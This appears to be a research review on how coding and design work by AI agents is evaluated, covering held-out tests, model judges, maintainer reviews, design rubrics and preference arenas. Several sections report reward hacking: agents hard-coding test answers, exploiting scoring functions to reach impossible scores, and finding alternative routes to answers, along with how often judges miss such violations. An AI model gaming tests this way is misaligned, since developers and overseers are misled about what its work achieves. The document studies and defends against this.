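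A compromise is to show agents some tests and hold back others, as EvilGenie did. On its fair problems, no program with hard-coded test answers passed all the held-out tests. Three heuristic solutions from Claude Code did pass, because the tests did not cover enough different inputs. The held-out tests also wrongly flagged some honest programs, but each of these failed only one held-out test. A developer can therefore treat a single failure as a reason to inspect the code, not as proof of cheating.

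Held-out tests work only as long as they aren't used in the search. If a developer runs 50 programs against them and keeps the best, the tests have become part of the objective, and the winner's score will be too high, as it would be with any noisy measure.

### Writing stronger tests

*Mutation testing* is a standard way to find gaps in a test suite. A tool introduces small errors into a working program and checks whether any test fails. Suppose the tool changes a correct sorting function so that it sorts only the first three numbers. The three-test suite from the start of this report would still pass, since none of its lists has more than three numbers. A developer could then add a test with a longer list. The method reveals missing tests only for the kinds of error that the tool introduces.

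SpecBench checks directly whether stronger visible tests help. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features, in some runs as complex as the held-out tests, and kept the held-out set the same. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. The SQL task has only 11 held-out tests, so that improvement amounts to about three tests. Zhao and colleagues conclude that richer tests help an agent that could build the feature but had no signal to do so, and can backfire when the combination is too hard for it. This again suggests that many of the gaps come from limited ability.

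Attacking the evaluator before using it has worked better, at least against cheating. Luo and colleagues describe a "hacker-fixer loop" in which one model looks for ways to pass a task dishonestly, another repairs the evaluator, and a third checks that honest solutions still pass. They found that 16% of 1,968 tasks in five benchmarks could be attacked using only the task description. On KernelBench, a set of GPU programming tasks, repairs cut the attacker's success rate from 62% to zero. That result covers only the attacks the model tried, and a stronger model might find others. Several other groups are working on stronger test suites, and *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) lists UTBoost and SWE-ABS as examples.

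Repaired tasks also need to be tested with new agent runs, as Luo and colleagues learned from three case studies. In one, they blocked the route an agent had used to reach the answer, and replaying its recorded steps no longer worked. A new run showed that the answer was still available elsewhere, so they had to repair the task again. In another, all three models had passed a robot-modelling task by retrieving an existing description. After the repair, only one of nine attempts succeeded, an honest solution by Claude Fable 5, so the original scores had been a very poor measure of how hard the task was.

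### Asking a model to check

Model judges detected cheating very well in EvilGenie's short contest programs. On the fair problems, GPT-5 missed no known case of cheating and raised one false alarm, while two older models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, made no errors. But the whole set contained only 12 true cases among 308 submissions. People also reviewed mainly the solutions that a judge or another check had flagged, so a cheating solution that escaped every check would count as honest.

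Judges do worse on larger programs. In ImpossibleBench, where every pass is a known violation, judges caught 86% to 89% of violations on contest problems. On SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. Zhao and colleagues cite a similar figure from TRACE, a collection of 517 recorded attempts, where GPT-5.2 detected 63% of the reward hacks. A judge reviewing multi-file changes will therefore probably miss a large share of violations, though newer judges may do better.

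Luo and colleagues use two judges with opposing roles. If the first accepts a pass, the second looks for a violation, and if the first objects, the second checks the evidence. A further model settles disagreements. To validate this, two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts. They agreed on 31, and the judges matched them on all 31. The eight cases on which the researchers disagreed are probably the hardest, so the perfect score is little evidence of the judges' accuracy on those.

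*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants shortcuts as traps in its 89 coding environments, so software can record when an agent takes one, without a judge. The labels are reliable, but they cover only the shortcuts that the researchers thought to plant.

Asking an agent to review its own work has had mixed results. In the study of GPU kernels and algorithms, the researchers sometimes showed the model its search history and asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark. When they did this after each new best score, the share of optimisations with no real benefit fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on algorithm problems. Reviewing after a random 15% of steps helped on kernels, but reviewing after 10% or 20% did not, which suggests that chance explains some of these differences.

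### Inspecting the winners of a search

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a program search system with an inspection step. After the evaluator scores a program, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. The search cannot use flagged programs as parents for new ones.

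Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on a single problem, placing 26 circles in a unit square without overlaps to maximise the sum of their radii. The inspector flagged an average of 7.8% of the programs written by GPT-5.2-Codex, and 16.6% when the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none of those written by the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The researchers conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but they compared two models on one task, with two runs in each condition.

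They did not measure how often the inspector was wrong. The inspector was GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, so the 0% could mean that it failed to recognise exploits by its own model. The runs without an inspector suggest otherwise, because the larger model reached scores above ten billion in them, while the smaller one never exceeded a plausible 2.636.

Inspection did not improve the best valid scores. Without the database, the larger model's best valid score was 2.63599 whether or not the inspector was on. With the database, its best score was slightly lower when the inspector was on. The smaller model's best scores were lower with the inspector on, both with and without the database. One reason may be that all the runs had the same token budget, and the larger model produced about a quarter fewer programs when some of the tokens went to inspection.

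The comparison also somewhat favoured the uninspected runs, because the researchers discarded any score above 3 before reporting the best one. Simple geometry justifies such a limit. The circles' total area is at most 1, so the squares of the radii add up to at most 1/π, and the sum of 26 radii can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. An evaluator could apply that limit during the search, and could also check directly that no circles overlap or leave the square. When a few lines of code can verify the answer, as they can here, such checks would take less compute and be more reliable than an inspector. An inspector is more useful on tasks like the SQL database, where no short program can check every requirement, but model judges have also missed the most in large programs.

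## Does code that passes tests satisfy the people who maintain it?

Better tests give stronger evidence that a program does what its specification requires, but maintainers also have to read, review and later change the code. In most open-source projects, a contributor proposes changes in a *pull request*, and a maintainer decides whether to merge them into the main code. That decision depends partly on things tests rarely measure, such as whether the change follows the project's conventions.

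### Maintainers as the evaluator

In March 2026, METR compared test results with maintainers' decisions on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues that people had screened for unfair tests. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes that GPT-5 and four Claude models, the latest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written for 95 of these issues. In the main results, a change counts as acceptable only if it passed the benchmark's tests and a maintainer would have merged it.

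METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each change, though some may have guessed. Hiding authorship matters because reviewers hold AI-written code to a different standard. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers rated how willing they were to accept revisions without asking for an explanation, given that the revisions had passed all automated checks. For refactoring, which restructures code without changing its behaviour, 146 reviewers rated the AI-written version lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher.

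Maintainers can also disagree with one another, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human-written changes. The projects had already merged all 47, but the reviewers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score was 34/68, or 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment, because every human change passed the tests.

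On average, acceptance was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of issues and produced a mergeable change on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes. Calculated from these rates, the rejected share is about 60% before the adjustment and a little over 40% after it.

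The baseline comes from only 47 changes, and METR's confidence intervals do not include the resulting uncertainty. From sampling error alone, the true baseline could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would be between 16 and 30 points across that range, so sampling error in the baseline is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

### Why maintainers rejected passing code

The maintainers could reject a change for three main reasons: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to fix the issue. Their reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without fixing the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the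 Anthropic models.

The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many rejections came from basic functional errors. Held-out tests can expose false accepts of this kind, but more tests of behaviour would not catch working code that is verbose or ignores the project's conventions.

METR's design was stricter than ordinary review in some ways and more lenient in others. Human contributors can usually revise their work after a review, but each agent had one attempt and no feedback, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work. The maintainers also had no *continuous integration*, the automatic tests and style checks that projects normally run on proposed changes. However, METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. METR assumed that maintainers would reject anything that failed the benchmark's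 tests. A check of failed changes to 27 issues found only one exception, although audits of SWE-bench have found more faulty tests than this result suggests.

The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so the differences between projects may reflect how strict individual reviewers were as much as the projects' standards.

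There is little evidence on whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a forum discussion of the result, one commenter objects that the study leaves out Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many users considered a noticeable improvement.

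### What working code lacked

In METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, without access to the tests that the original developers had written. It passed those tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood.

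Four of the 15 passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing faults, and two had other quality problems. One still got the core behaviour wrong. METR estimated these four would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the average time the original developers needed for a task. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and METR calls the time estimates very rough.

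One task asked for a function that extracts part of a string, counting an emoji as one character even if the computer stores it as several. The agent's version finds the number of characters by counting the breaks between them and adding one. It then checks whether that number is zero, which can never happen. The check doesn't affect the output, so a test cannot detect it, but the next person to edit the function has to work out why it is there.

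Both projects are large and have high standards. Missing documentation might not matter in a small program that one person maintains. Some of these faults also seem easy to correct with clearer instructions, and METR had spent only a few hours refining its prompts.

### Turning maintainers' standards into a score

Nobody appears to have repeated the March study with newer models. The closest successor is FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 tasks described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026). Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, which sells a coding agent, built it with more than 20 open-source maintainers. The maintainers wrote the tasks and decided what each solution must do before they would merge it. Software checks most of these requirements, and a model judge grades qualities such as readability. A solution that misses any essential requirement scores zero, and the others receive a weighted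 grade.

Some requirements concern only how easily people can change the code later. In one task, agents had to send all warnings through a new logging function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, but the solution failed because a later change to the logging function would affect only the first line.

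FrontierCode also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. This catches tests that pass whether or not the agent has fixed anything.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The last score is low partly because of the choice of tasks, as the averages imply a score of roughly 87% on the easiest 50. By October 2026, LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% on a revised version of the 100-task set. Newer models are probably getting better at meeting these standards, but the revision makes the two scores hard to compare. Both scores are also average grades, not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge.

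A written rubric may also miss part of a maintainer's judgement. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that many of the objections maintainers raised to low-quality AI contributions were subjective, such as that a change was pointless. Judging whether a change is pointless requires knowledge of the project and some agreement within its community about what is worth adding.

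### A merge is a proxy too

Maintainers can accept code that doesn't work as described. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes in which coding agents claimed to fix a performance problem. Nine gave no significant gain on the main workload or slowed it down. Nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests didn't cover. In most cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the unfixed code.

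*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects merged 73.5% of the AI-written refactorings it studied, although many of them introduced new warnings from an automatic code checker. That rate is much higher than in METR's study, but people may have selected or revised these changes before a maintainer judged them. Readers therefore can't learn much about a model from a merge rate unless they also know how the changes were selected and reviewed.

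### A target of twice as many pull requests

Some companies set targets for merged pull requests. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer set such a target in June 2025. Engineers were to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after adopting the tools, and compared that with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI increased output 1.46-fold at April 2026 levels of use. Only about 12% of that increase came as soon as developers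 adopted AI, and the rest grew with accumulated use. The estimate of this later growth is less certain, because productive developers also use the tools more.

Developers could meet such a target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. He and colleagues found no sign of this, as the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. They consider this evidence against gaming, but it doesn't show what the added code was worth. Some of the extra bug fixes may have repaired faults in AI-written code, but the company's records can't show whether they did.

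Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, which implies that roughly nine times as many had no human review. A merge was therefore weaker evidence of human approval at the end of this period than at the start, although a count of merges weights both equally.

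Reversals of merged changes did not rise as a share of the total. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that this measure can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain. They also regard the productivity gain as an upper bound for the industry, because the company had many new projects and did not limit AI spending. In projects begun before 2022, the estimated gain from adopting AI was only 12% and not statistically significant.

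### From code to software that people use

Pull requests are an intermediate step towards finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to measure how much of the gains in coding carried through to finished software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for developers who used all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

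| Measure | Level after adoption (before = 1) | What an increase shows |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | More text, whether or not the program needed it |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 | More coding activity |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | More changes ready for review |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | Work spread over more programs |
| Releases | 1.3 | More versions offered to users |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work at the later stages. In their model, each stage combines AI-assisted output with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version with equal weights gives output Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where X is the amount of code and H is human effort. If X rises from 1 to 2.8 while H stays at 1, Y rises from 1 to only 1.24, and no amount of additional code would raise it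 above 1.26.

In the study's four app marketplaces, the number of new apps increased overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may take time to discover them, and the data cannot separate these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies write for internal use. These results show that coding activity greatly overstates the increase in software that people use, but they don't show that AI-written code is worse.

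### Asking for the next change

None of these counts measures how easy the code is to change. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this. They took issues from SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, removed the bodies of the functions involved, and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only versions that passed the existing tests. An agent then tried to solve the original issue, starting from either code written by the same model or the original human code.

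Across four models and four benchmarks, success was lower on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, higher in three and equal in one. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5 gained 3.1 points on one benchmark but lost 12.5 on another. The second benchmark had only 16 shared tasks, so that loss was two tasks. On average, success fell by about 8 points for refactoring and 4 for bug fixes.

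The design slightly favours human code because the tests for the second change came from developers working with the human version, and the models may have seen that version in training. The study also shows only how well agents can build on the code, and people may have different difficulties.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents extend their own programs over three to eight stages. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total, and the agents never see the tests. No agent completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of stages. This standard is strict because each stage includes all the earlier tests, so one old mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5 passed the core tests at 66.8% of stages. The paper also cites EvoClaw, a benchmark that chains agent-written code across 98 milestones, where pass rates fell from 80%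 to 38%.

SlopCodeBench also measures two properties of the code. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicated or match patterns of wasteful code. *Structural erosion* measures how much of a program's complexity is in a few complicated functions. A function's mass is its cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through it) times the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a 100-line function with complexity 16 has a mass of 160, and four 25-line functions with complexity 4 each have a combined mass of 80. A program made of these five functions has an erosion of 160/240, or 67%.

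Agent-written programs averaged 68% erosion and 44% verbosity, compared with 34% and 19% in 473 human-maintained projects. Erosion increased over time in 77% of agent runs and 53% of the human projects. The comparison is somewhat biased because the researchers based their verbosity rules partly on habits they had seen in agents' code.

It is also unclear how well such measures predict later trouble. Patel and colleagues found that traditional measures, including cyclomatic complexity, mostly did not explain why agents succeeded on human code but not on agent code. Differences in input checking and error handling were better predictors. A team that made low erosion an objective could therefore end up with shorter functions that are no easier to change.

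Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid. With GPT-5.5, erosion fell from 49% to 21%, well below the human average, and verbosity fell from 32% to 21%. But the share of stages where the program passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. For most of the models tested, the prompt improved the code's initial quality but did not stop it from declining in later stages.

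## How can design quality be scored?

No test can settle whether a design is good, so any score rests on human judgement at some point. Creativity researchers have traditionally relied on panels of experts. In the *consensual assessment technique*, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile described in 1982, experts rate a set of works independently, without agreeing on criteria first, and researchers average the ratings. In *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) call this a validated approach for ranking creative work.

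The average of several judges' ratings is more reliable than any one judge's rating. Earlier research that Jung and colleagues cite found that people agree only moderately when they rate visual appeal. If two judges' ratings have a correlation of 0.3, the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychological testing, gives the average of k judges' ratings a reliability of 0.3k / (1 + 0.3(k − 1)). That is 0.3 for one judge, 0.68 for five and 0.81 for ten.

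Expert ratings take a lot of time. If an AI system produces 15 drafts of a page, ten experts have to make 150 ratings before the system can continue. Developers therefore use rubrics, pairwise votes and model judges, often in combination.

### Writing taste into a rubric

In March 2026, Anthropic published a staff member's account of trying to get Claude to design better web pages. Without special instructions, Claude produced safe, predictable layouts, and it praised even mediocre pages when it graded its own work. The author therefore had one agent build each page and another grade it on four criteria:

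- Design quality: whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood.
- Originality: whether the page shows deliberate choices instead of templates and default components.
- Craft: spacing, contrast and other technical basics.
- Functionality: whether users can find the main actions and complete their tasks.

Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so the author gave more weight to design quality and originality. As with the photograph-labelling programs earlier, such weights can change which design wins, so a bold page may beat a conventional one that is easier to use. When the author later adapted the method to whole applications, each criterion had a minimum score, so a strong result on one could not make up for failure on another.

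The author calibrated the evaluator using examples with detailed scores, so that its grades matched one person's taste, the author's own. In each round, the evaluator opened the page in a browser, explored it and wrote a critique. The other agent then refined the design or started again. Each page went through 5 to 15 rounds, which took up to four hours. For a Dutch art museum's website, the agent had produced a polished dark landing page by the ninth round. In the tenth, it replaced this with a three-dimensional gallery that visitors explore through doorways.

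The rubric's wording also affected the designs directly, because both the designer and the grader had the criteria in their prompts. The phrase "the best designs are museum quality" pushed designs towards one look. Even first-round pages, which had received no feedback, were noticeably better than pages made without the criteria, so some of the improvement came from telling Claude what to aim for rather than from scoring the results.

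Scores generally rose over the rounds and then levelled off, but the author regularly preferred a middle round to the last one. The later designs may have exploited the evaluator's preferences, or the scores may have been noisy. Either way, it makes sense to save the design from every round and let a person choose.

This is a case report without a controlled comparison. The author shaped the evaluator around their own preferences and used those same preferences to judge whether the experiment had worked. In a stronger test, other people would compare these pages with pages revised the same number of times without an evaluator, and they wouldn't know which were which.

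### From votes to scores

A score of 7 out of 10 can mean different things to different people. Pairwise voting avoids this problem by asking only which of two designs is better. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns the votes into scores by giving each competitor a strength s and assuming that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 2, A should win 60% of their comparisons. Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the scale used for chess ratings, R = 400 × log₁₀(s). When A wins a share p of its comparisons with B, the difference between their ratings is

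R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

For a 60% win rate, that is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points.

The model can also predict results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C about 69% of the time. This works only if a single number can describe each competitor's strength. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strengths can reproduce those preferences.

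Jung and colleagues used pairwise votes to compare ten AI tools that build websites from written descriptions. In August 2025, each tool built a site for each of 30 client briefs. The researchers invited 194 professionals, who saw two sites side by side without knowing which tools had made them. They had to view both in full and choose the one they would be more likely to deliver to a client. The researchers chose that question to draw on professional standards rather than personal taste.

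Orchids ranked first in the 4,075 votes, with a win rate of 67.5%, and Replit ranked last, with 38.9%. The researchers calculated the ratings with TrueSkill, a relative of the Bradley–Terry model that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. The middle of the ranking is unclear because the uncertainty ranges overlap. Even the ranges for Orchids and second-placed Figma Make overlap. Figma Make also worked from shortened briefs because it accepts only 500 characters.

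The 1,350 possible pairs of sites received only about three votes each on average. This may be enough to compare tools across 30 briefs, but it is weak evidence about any one site. Jung and colleagues define quality as the chance that a professional designer prefers a layout, but only 65.5% of the panel listed themselves as designers. Many of the others were web developers or researchers.

### Public design arenas

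Public arenas collect far more votes by letting anyone take part. In Code Arena, run by the company Arena, users describe a website or app, try two versions from unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its ranking included 391,241 votes on 90 models by 19 June 2026, according to Arena (2026). The leading model, Claude Fable 5, had 1,654 points, and GLM-5.2 had 1,593. On the chess rating scale, a 61-point lead means Claude Fable 5 should win about 59% of comparisons with GLM-5.2.

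Arena's *FAQ* describes the voters as AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. They choose their own tasks, which include games, brand sites and data applications. *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, which the company published under its former name, LMArena, says that voters assess functionality, usability and fidelity as well as design and taste. They combine all of these in one vote, so if a voter chooses the plainer page because a button on the other one did not work, that vote counts the same in the ranking as any other vote.

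Design Arena focuses more on taste. In each session, a voter ranks the work of four models through five head-to-head choices, which feed into a Bradley–Terry ranking. Its founder, posting as grace77 in *Launch HN*, said the voters are real users from around the world who judge websites, images, video and other visuals.

A vote does not record why someone preferred a design or how strongly. It also cannot show whether either design was good, since one of two poor pages can still win. UI-Bench has the same limitation because it included no human-made sites. A 50% win rate may mean that everyone finds two designs equally good, or that half the voters love one and half the other. A designer who wants to please a particular audience needs to know which is the case.

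The rankings can mislead in other ways. University of Michigan's *Why AI leaderboards are inaccurate and how to fix them* reports that Bradley–Terry ratings may overrate newer models when models have had unequal numbers of comparisons. Arena also earns money by selling evaluations to model developers and other firms, and it lets companies test unreleased models under code names. If a company tests several versions and releases only the highest-scoring one, that version's initial score will probably be too high, because noise affects which version comes out on top.

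### How well do model judges agree with people?

A model judge can grade a page in minutes, so developers often use one when a panel or a vote would take too long. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested model judges on 654 pairs of web pages from WebDev Arena, Code Arena's predecessor.

To check the original votes, they first had two experts judge 100 of the pairs again, with ties allowed. The experts agreed with each other on 65% of the pairs and with the original voters on 53%. When the researchers excluded ties, these figures rose to 91.3% and 77.4%. So the experts disagreed mainly about whether one page was clearly better, and seldom about which page to prefer. Even without ties, the original votes differed from the experts' choices almost a quarter of the time.

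To get more consistent reference labels, Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric averaging about 30 yes-or-no checks for each request. The checks covered the page's purpose, visible elements and interactive features. Two of the researchers then tried both pages and chose the better one or declared a tie, using the rubric as a guide in difficult cases. They agreed on 89.7% of a sample.

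The annotators agreed partly because they followed the same list. The guidelines also required them to put working features ahead of appearance unless the request was mainly about design, and the researchers had already removed requests that involved little interaction. The labels therefore measure how well a web application works more than how good it looks.

The best judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with the labels on 70.3% of pairs, compared with 84.6% for people. A judge that always chose the same side would have scored at most 42%. On average, judges did more than eight percentage points worse when they graded each page separately instead of comparing the two.

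The judges depended much more on code than on appearance. GPT-4.1 scored 69.6% with only the code and 60.6% with only a screenshot. Adding the screenshot to the code raised its score by less than a percentage point. The labels emphasise working features, which probably explains some of this difference, but the result is still a poor sign for using such a judge to grade visual design.

Li and colleagues identified three common errors:

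- The order of the pages affected the result. When the researchers swapped two pages, GPT-4.1 changed its preference in about 17% of cases, usually because it favoured whichever came second. Telling judges to ignore the order did not solve the problem.
- Judges took requirements too literally. One request called for a "Demonstration" rating, and the page had a "Presentation" rating that did the same job. People accepted it, but the judges did not.
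- Judges misjudged whether features worked. When GPT-4.1 read the code, it recognised 90% of the tasks that a page could perform, but 28% of those it approved did not work. An agent that tried the page itself was wrong about only 18% of the tasks it approved, but it recognised only 70% of the working ones, partly because it failed to carry out some of the steps.

Reading code therefore led to more false accepts, while using the page led to more false rejects. Overall accuracy was 75.1% in both cases.

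*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on 6,858 Code Arena votes. Gemini 3 Flash predicted 65.6% of the votes from code alone, and 69.1% when it also had a record of another agent using each page. GPT-5.6 Luna did not benefit significantly from such records. A smaller model that the researchers trained on earlier votes predicted about 70%.

These results are not directly comparable with WebDevJudge because Chi and colleagues removed ties, which means guessing would score 50%. Disagreement between people also limits how well any judge can do. If experts would match only about 77% of these votes, as in Li and colleagues' check, then 70% is closer to the practical limit than the gap to 100% suggests. This is only a rough guide, because the votes came from different periods and went through different filters.

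Newer models may be improving faster on other design tasks. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 scored 0.48 against the majority view of human annotators and GPT-5.5 scored 0.59, compared with an average of 0.72 between experts. GPT-5.4's judgements were at first too generous, and adding one sentence asking for conservative judgements raised its score from 0.40 to 0.48.

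### Ranking models and choosing pages

A judge can rank models well even if it often disagrees with people when comparing individual pages. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team that develops the Qwen models, tested a judge that graded pages with checklists averaging 26 items. Its ranking of eight models correlated with the human ranking at 0.81 to 0.91, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Those figures are below half, probably because ties counted as a third possible result.

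Averaging explains how both results can be true. Suppose one model always makes better pages than another, and a judge picks the better page 60% of the time. Over 100 independent comparisons, the judge has about a 97% chance of favouring the better model overall. But a developer who uses the judge to choose between two drafts will get the worse one 40% of the time.

Averaging comparisons does not remove a bias that affects all of them, such as a preference for longer code. It also helps less when models are close in quality. In *UXBench* (2026), automated scoring and six human reviewers both ranked GPT-5.4 first, but they ordered several mid-ranked models differently. The paper recommends automated scores for broad screening and human ratings for close comparisons.

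### One overall grade or many small ones?

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, found that splitting a rubric into separate criteria made a model's grades less accurate. Developers often split rubrics this way to make a judge more consistent. In the simpler method, a model received the whole rubric and gave one grade. In the other, a model first split the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and software chose weights for them using 85 synthetic examples.

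The researchers compared these methods on school essays and on HarmBench, where graders assess how far a chatbot complied with a harmful request. The table shows each method's average distance from the experts' grades, as a percentage of the scale.

| Model | Essays, whole rubric | Essays, split rubric | HarmBench, whole rubric | HarmBench, split rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 9.8 | 23.5 |
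| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 | 14.2 | 11.4 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 15.5 | 10.5 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 | 16.7 | 14.6 | 25.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 | 18.0 | 13.3 | 38.7 |

Splitting the rubric increased the error for every model on both tasks. The increase was large on HarmBench but small on essays, and GPT-4.1's essay grades hardly changed. Dev and colleagues suspect that the split rubrics fitted the synthetic examples too closely, so the higher error may come partly from how they set the weights, not from using separate criteria.

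Neither task closely resembles design. Essay grading is closer, because a grader has to form an overall view of quality, but it involves no images, layout or interaction. HarmBench tests whether a model complied, not how good its output was. The study also left out reasoning models, which might handle split rubrics differently.

Work on web pages supports splitting. In *WebVR* (2026), models recreated pages from videos, and judges graded the results using code and video. The judges' agreement with design experts rose from 64.0% without a rubric to 86.7% with a detailed checklist. This is consistent with the results of Dev and colleagues, because they gave the judge a rubric in both conditions. The *WebVR* task also had a target to copy, so a checklist could cover much of what mattered.

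Li and colleagues found that when judges compared two pages, asking only which was better worked about as well as giving them criteria. When judges graded one page at a time, yes-or-no checks worked much better than five-point scales. This test gave the checks an advantage, because the human annotators had used the same ones.

Separate checks therefore seem most useful for requirements that a page either meets or fails, such as a working menu. They are less suited to Anthropic's first criterion, that a design should feel like a coherent whole and not a collection of parts. A page's colours, type and images could each pass their checks but not belong together, so a judge also needs to assess the page as a whole.

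### Using a judge as a training reward

Developers train image generators on predicted preferences, and some now train models that build web pages the same way. The Qwen team found that when judges were given only code and screenshots, models learned to write more and more code, which raised their scores. Giving the judge recordings of the page in use as well led to better test scores and kept code length stable.

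Chi and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained two versions of a small Qwen model. They rewarded one using a preference model that read only code, and the other using a preference model that saw only a record of the page in use. Each version scored higher on its own reward, but the version trained on page use wrote 35.7% less code, and 11.5% of its pages failed to build, compared with 18.7% for the version trained on code.

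Among pages that built and displayed correctly, the version trained on page use also gained 6.7 percentage points in win rate over the original model. If that means it won 56.7% of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a lead of about 47 rating points. Chi and colleagues estimate a lead of more than 50 on Arena's leaderboard. Another model judge, which the researchers had calibrated to Arena's data, decided those comparisons, so the result does not show directly that people would prefer the new pages.

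## What happens when images are optimised for predicted preference?

An image generator can produce far more pictures than people can rate, so developers often train it against a preference model. PickScore and the HPS series are common examples.

### How the training works

The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and the preference model scores each of them. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses groups of 16. Each image's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four images score 20, 21, 22 and 25, their advantages are about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. Training then moves the generator towards the fourth image and away from the first two.

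An advantage measures an image's score only relative to the rest of its group. If all four images show a deformed hand, the highest-scoring one still gets a positive advantage. Scores of 22.00, 22.01, 22.02 and 22.05 would give the same four advantages as before, although such small differences could be noise.

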